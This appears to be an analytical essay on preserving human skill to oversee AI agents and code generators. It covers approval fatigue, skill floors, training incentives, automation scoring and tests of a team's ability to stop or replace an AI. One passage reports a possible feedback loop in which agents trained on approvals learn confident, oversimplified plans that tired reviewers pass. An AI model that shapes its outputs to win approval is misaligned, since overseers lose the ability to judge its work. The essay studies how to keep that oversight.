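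Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people have to judge what an AI agent is doing while it does it, because agents can delete files or spend money and developers can't test every possible sequence of actions in advance. But users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Mitchell and her colleagues warn that if a developer treats these approvals as evidence of good work and trains an agent on them, the training may reward confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve without much thought. They call this a potential feedback loop and don't show that it has happened in any particular system.

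Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and planted errors, with a break or retraining for people who miss them. They also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from the work's approval.

They answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and her colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.
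- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but users rarely study every detail, and explanations can be wrong or make people trust the system too much. Better software also can't prevent the fatigue of a long session.
- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, while current laws and safety frameworks already require oversight.

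These are good reasons not to assume that the problem will go away on its own, but they don't show how much practice is worthwhile. Some of the evidence is weak, such as users' own reports of losing concentration and early findings of reduced brain connectivity during essay writing with AI. The remedies also have drawbacks. Mitchell and her colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers' behavior is a form of workplace surveillance and that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

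### Lowest expected cost or a guaranteed minimum?

An organization can choose the level of skill that minimizes the cost of practice and training plus the average harm from missed errors. A rare interruption then has little effect on that choice, however badly it goes. Alternatively, the organization can set a minimum share of errors that it must be able to find whenever an interruption comes.

These aims can conflict. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organization with the strongest checker misses the fewest errors on average (8.8 percent) but the most during interruptions (41.3 percent). It has the lowest expected cost, but it would fall below a 50 percent floor when its checker first stopped.

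Gan and Gan also calculate the cost of meeting that floor, in the model's own units. All three organizations start with the same skill.

| Checker | Lowest expected cost per period | Extra cost of a 50% floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.835 | 0 | 1.835 |
| Medium | 1.203 | 0 | 1.203 |
| Strong | 0.701 | 0.106 | 0.807 |

The floor adds no cost with the two poorer checkers, because those organizations would keep enough skill anyway. With the strong checker it adds about 15 percent, but the total cost is still a third lower than with the medium checker. The organization can therefore buy the strong checker and spend about a fifth of the savings on keeping people able to work without it.

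The extra cost is fairly small partly because the organization doesn't have to keep doing all its old manual work. In the model, the first units of skill cost much less to get from dedicated training than from routine practice. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. They caution that each organization would have to check whether its exercises cover the range of cases that ordinary work used to provide.

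An organization has less reason to meet a floor voluntarily when other people suffer from its errors. With the medium checker, an organization that bears only 30 percent of the harm would keep enough skill to find 23 percent of errors at the start of an interruption, instead of 50 percent. Meeting the floor would raise its costs, whereas it would add no cost if the organization bore all the harm. This is an argument for liability, or for a rule set by customers or a regulator.

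To minimize expected cost, an organization also has to know how often interruptions occur and how long they last, which average availability doesn't show. Suppose a checker is down a fifth of the time. If each period's outcome is independent of the last, outages average 1.25 periods, and Gan and Gan value a first unit of skill at 2.46. In their main simulation, the checker is down for the same share of the time, but outages average more than eight periods. A first unit of skill is then worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. An organization that has had one outage in ten years can't estimate these patterns well, but a floor doesn't depend on them. A floor also applies if errors become more common during an interruption, which could make a plan based on average error rates too weak.

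Somebody still has to choose the floor, because the model doesn't determine whether 50 percent is enough. A strict floor can also waste money on preparing for an interruption that would do little damage. Expected cost is a reasonable guide when the organization can correct its mistakes and compensate the people affected. A floor makes more sense where a few missed errors could kill someone or destroy the organization, because a low average cost wouldn't make up for that harm.

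### Accepting more false alarms

Accepting more false alarms reduces the reserve a team needs and can also help a team that has kept too little skill. If the organization with the strong checker accepts a false-alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5, the share of errors it finds at the start of an interruption rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

The cost depends on how common errors are. The table assumes 200 changes a week.

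| Faulty changes a week | Extra faults found | Extra sound changes rejected | Extra rejections per extra fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.8 | 27 | About 5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 30 | About 51 |

Five unnecessary rejections may be worth accepting to catch one more fault that would expose customers' records, but fifty-one would be hard to justify for a spelling mistake on a web page. If the same reviewers have to re-examine the rejected changes, the backlog will grow faster, and managers may start approving changes without a check.

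In the simulation, this change alone is just enough to meet the 50 percent floor on the first day. The organization could therefore accept delays during an interruption instead of paying for extra skill all the time. But Gan and Gan hold skill fixed in this comparison. They don't calculate how much less skill an organization might keep if it planned to use the higher rate.

### Paying for skill that can leave

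So far we have assumed that the organization that pays for skill also gets the benefit. Singh and colleagues model what happens when workers can take their skill to another employer. The model has two periods, and in its main version all firms pay the same wage for the same skill. They do not test its predictions on real firms.

The analysis starts with a single firm whose workers can't leave. The firm engages workers only so that someone capable is available when the AI fails. It concentrates on the least skilled workers because they have the most to learn and building up their skill adds less to the wage bill. It stops engaging a worker once they are skilled enough to serve as a fallback. The firm invests less in workers' skill if it expects the AI to become more reliable, but a more capable AI that fails just as often makes no difference, because workers' skill matters only during failures.

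The model also puts a number on Bainbridge's point that the most reliable systems give people the least practice. Workers keep their present skill if engagement equals

γ / (φπ + γ)

With the rates in the earlier table, this is 0.86 if the AI fails 10% of the time and 0.98 if it fails 1% of the time.

When workers can choose between two firms, engagement also helps firms recruit. Workers prefer jobs that will make them more valuable later, so firms that can't compete on pay can compete on what people learn. This motive favors more skilled workers who are still somewhat below the AI's level, because engaging them reduces output less and each gain in skill adds more to their future wages. Mobility can therefore shift a firm's investment from its weakest workers to some of its strongest. That may help recruitment but leave too few people able to do ordinary work during an interruption.

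Worker mobility can also reduce investment in training. If workers pay little attention to what a job teaches them, a firm gains few recruits by training people and still risks losing those it has trained. In one numerical example with two identical firms, one ends up engaging its workers fully, while the other doesn't engage them at all but benefits when skilled workers move. The firm that doesn't invest earns 7.732 per worker, and the one that does earns 7.465.

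This example shows that free-riding can benefit a firm, not that it usually does. The AI in it fails 72 percent of the time in the first period and 48 percent in the second, far more often than most companies would tolerate. The example also has an outcome in which both firms invest equally. Still, the problem is familiar from other kinds of training, and it gives an industry a reason to set shared requirements for practice. Every US nuclear plant has to give its licensed operators a minimum number of shifts, so no plant can save money by leaving the practice to its competitors.

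### Scoring lost expertise

A company deciding whether to automate a role can usually estimate the savings but has no figure for the expertise it may lose. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a protocol to fill this gap. They work at Santander AI Lab and designed it for financial services. It doesn't put a price on expertise in money. Instead, it gives each role risk scores from 0 to 1 and applies these checks in order, stopping at the first failure:

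1. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15 percent. Otherwise, people keep the role.
2. The risk from losing tacit knowledge, meaning judgment that comes from experience and is hard to write down, must be below 0.70. Otherwise, people keep the role.
3. The risk to resilience, such as having no manual fallback, must be below 0.70. Otherwise, people keep the role.
4. Regulatory risk must be below 0.70. Otherwise, AI does the work and a person supervises.
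5. The risk to trust and working relationships must be below 0.70. Otherwise, AI assists and a person decides.
6. A weighted average of the four risk scores must be below 0.60. Otherwise, AI does the work and a person supervises.

The score for tacit knowledge is

0.4 × (1 − C) + 0.3 × I + 0.3 × M

where C is how far the company can write the judgment down as rules, I is how hard the expertise would be to rebuild, and M is how much harm mistakes could do. In one example, a senior role with C = 0.41, I = 0.44 and M = 0.64 scores 0.56 and passes. Entering invoice data scores 0.00, and the company can automate it. Reviewing major software designs scores 0.80 and stays with people, even though automating it would cut costs by half.

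The protocol also checks for losses that build up across several decisions. It gives a warning if automated steps account for at least 80 percent of the working time in a process, even if each step passed on its own. This could catch the "salami slicing" that British nuclear inspectors watch for. But the warning disappears if regulation requires a person at one of the steps, even though that requirement doesn't prove the person could still do the work.

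Writing down these judgments before automating a role is useful because managers then have to explain why they think they can do without the expertise. The numbers deserve less confidence. Experts at the laboratory agreed on the weights among themselves, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have not yet reported validation results or measured whether two analysts would give the same role similar scores. One part of the resilience score also seems to work backwards. A role that detects new kinds of threats scores about 0.17 lower for risk than an otherwise identical role that doesn't, although losing it would seem more dangerous.

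A company that keeps a role may still lose the skill, since a software designer may let an AI assistant do most of the thinking. Where the protocol recommends human supervision, it may create the kind of job in which Mitchell and her colleagues expect skill to decline. The company would need unaided tests to find out whether people in these roles can still do the work it kept them for.

### When people can't redo the work

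For some work, it may no longer be realistic to require that people be able to do all of it without AI. Anthropic, an AI company, has said that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Singh and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI generates about three-quarters of the company's new code and engineers approve it. Google's share was about half in late 2025. Both companies sell AI and are describing their own use of it.

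The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much code people still write. Suppose a company's programmers used to write 100 changes a week, and AI now writes 80 percent of all changes. If the programmers now write 20 changes a week and AI writes 80, they have lost most of their practice at writing code. If they still write 100 and AI writes 400, they have as much practice as before but five times as many changes to check.

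The figures show even less about checking capability, since a high share is compatible with excellent or very poor checking. Merged code is what remains after a company has rejected or corrected other work, so a company that rejects half of what its AI writes could report the same share as one that rejects nothing. Google reports that engineers approve the code, but not how long they spend reviewing it, which tools help them or how many planted faults they would find unaided.

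If AI writes 400 changes a week, a team of ten probably can't replace it by hand. It may not need to. It could release fewer changes during an interruption and keep the service running, provided that it retained some narrower abilities. Each of these can have its own test:

| Ability | What to test |
|---|---|
| Specify | People write the requirements and acceptance tests without AI. The acceptance tests must then reject prepared faulty versions and accept sound ones. |
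| Sample | People choose a random sample of changes and examine it thoroughly without the usual tools. Testers score the faults found and the false alarms. |
| Reject | A delivery with a serious known fault arrives close to a deadline. Somebody has to find the fault and use their authority to refuse the delivery. |
| Stop | The team halts the AI's work and returns to the last sound version. Testers record how long this takes and whether the service keeps running. |
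| Switch supplier | The team runs a real but limited service with another supplier's tool and judges the results by its own acceptance tests. |

Sampling lets a small team check a large amount of work, but the reviewers still need skill. If 2 percent of changes are faulty, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one faulty change. If the reviewers recognize only half of the faults, they have about a 78 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling also leaves most of the faulty changes in place, so the team has to decide in advance what it will do if it finds even one, such as checking everything of the same kind or stopping releases.

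The other tests have limits too. Stopping a service that customers depend on may do more harm than a fault, so the team has to know which parts it can safely switch off. A second supplier's AI may make the same mistakes as the first. A team that passed all five tests might still be unable to write the software itself. But it would have shown that it can say what it needs, recognize some bad work, refuse it and keep operating at a lower volume, which may be enough for many organizations.
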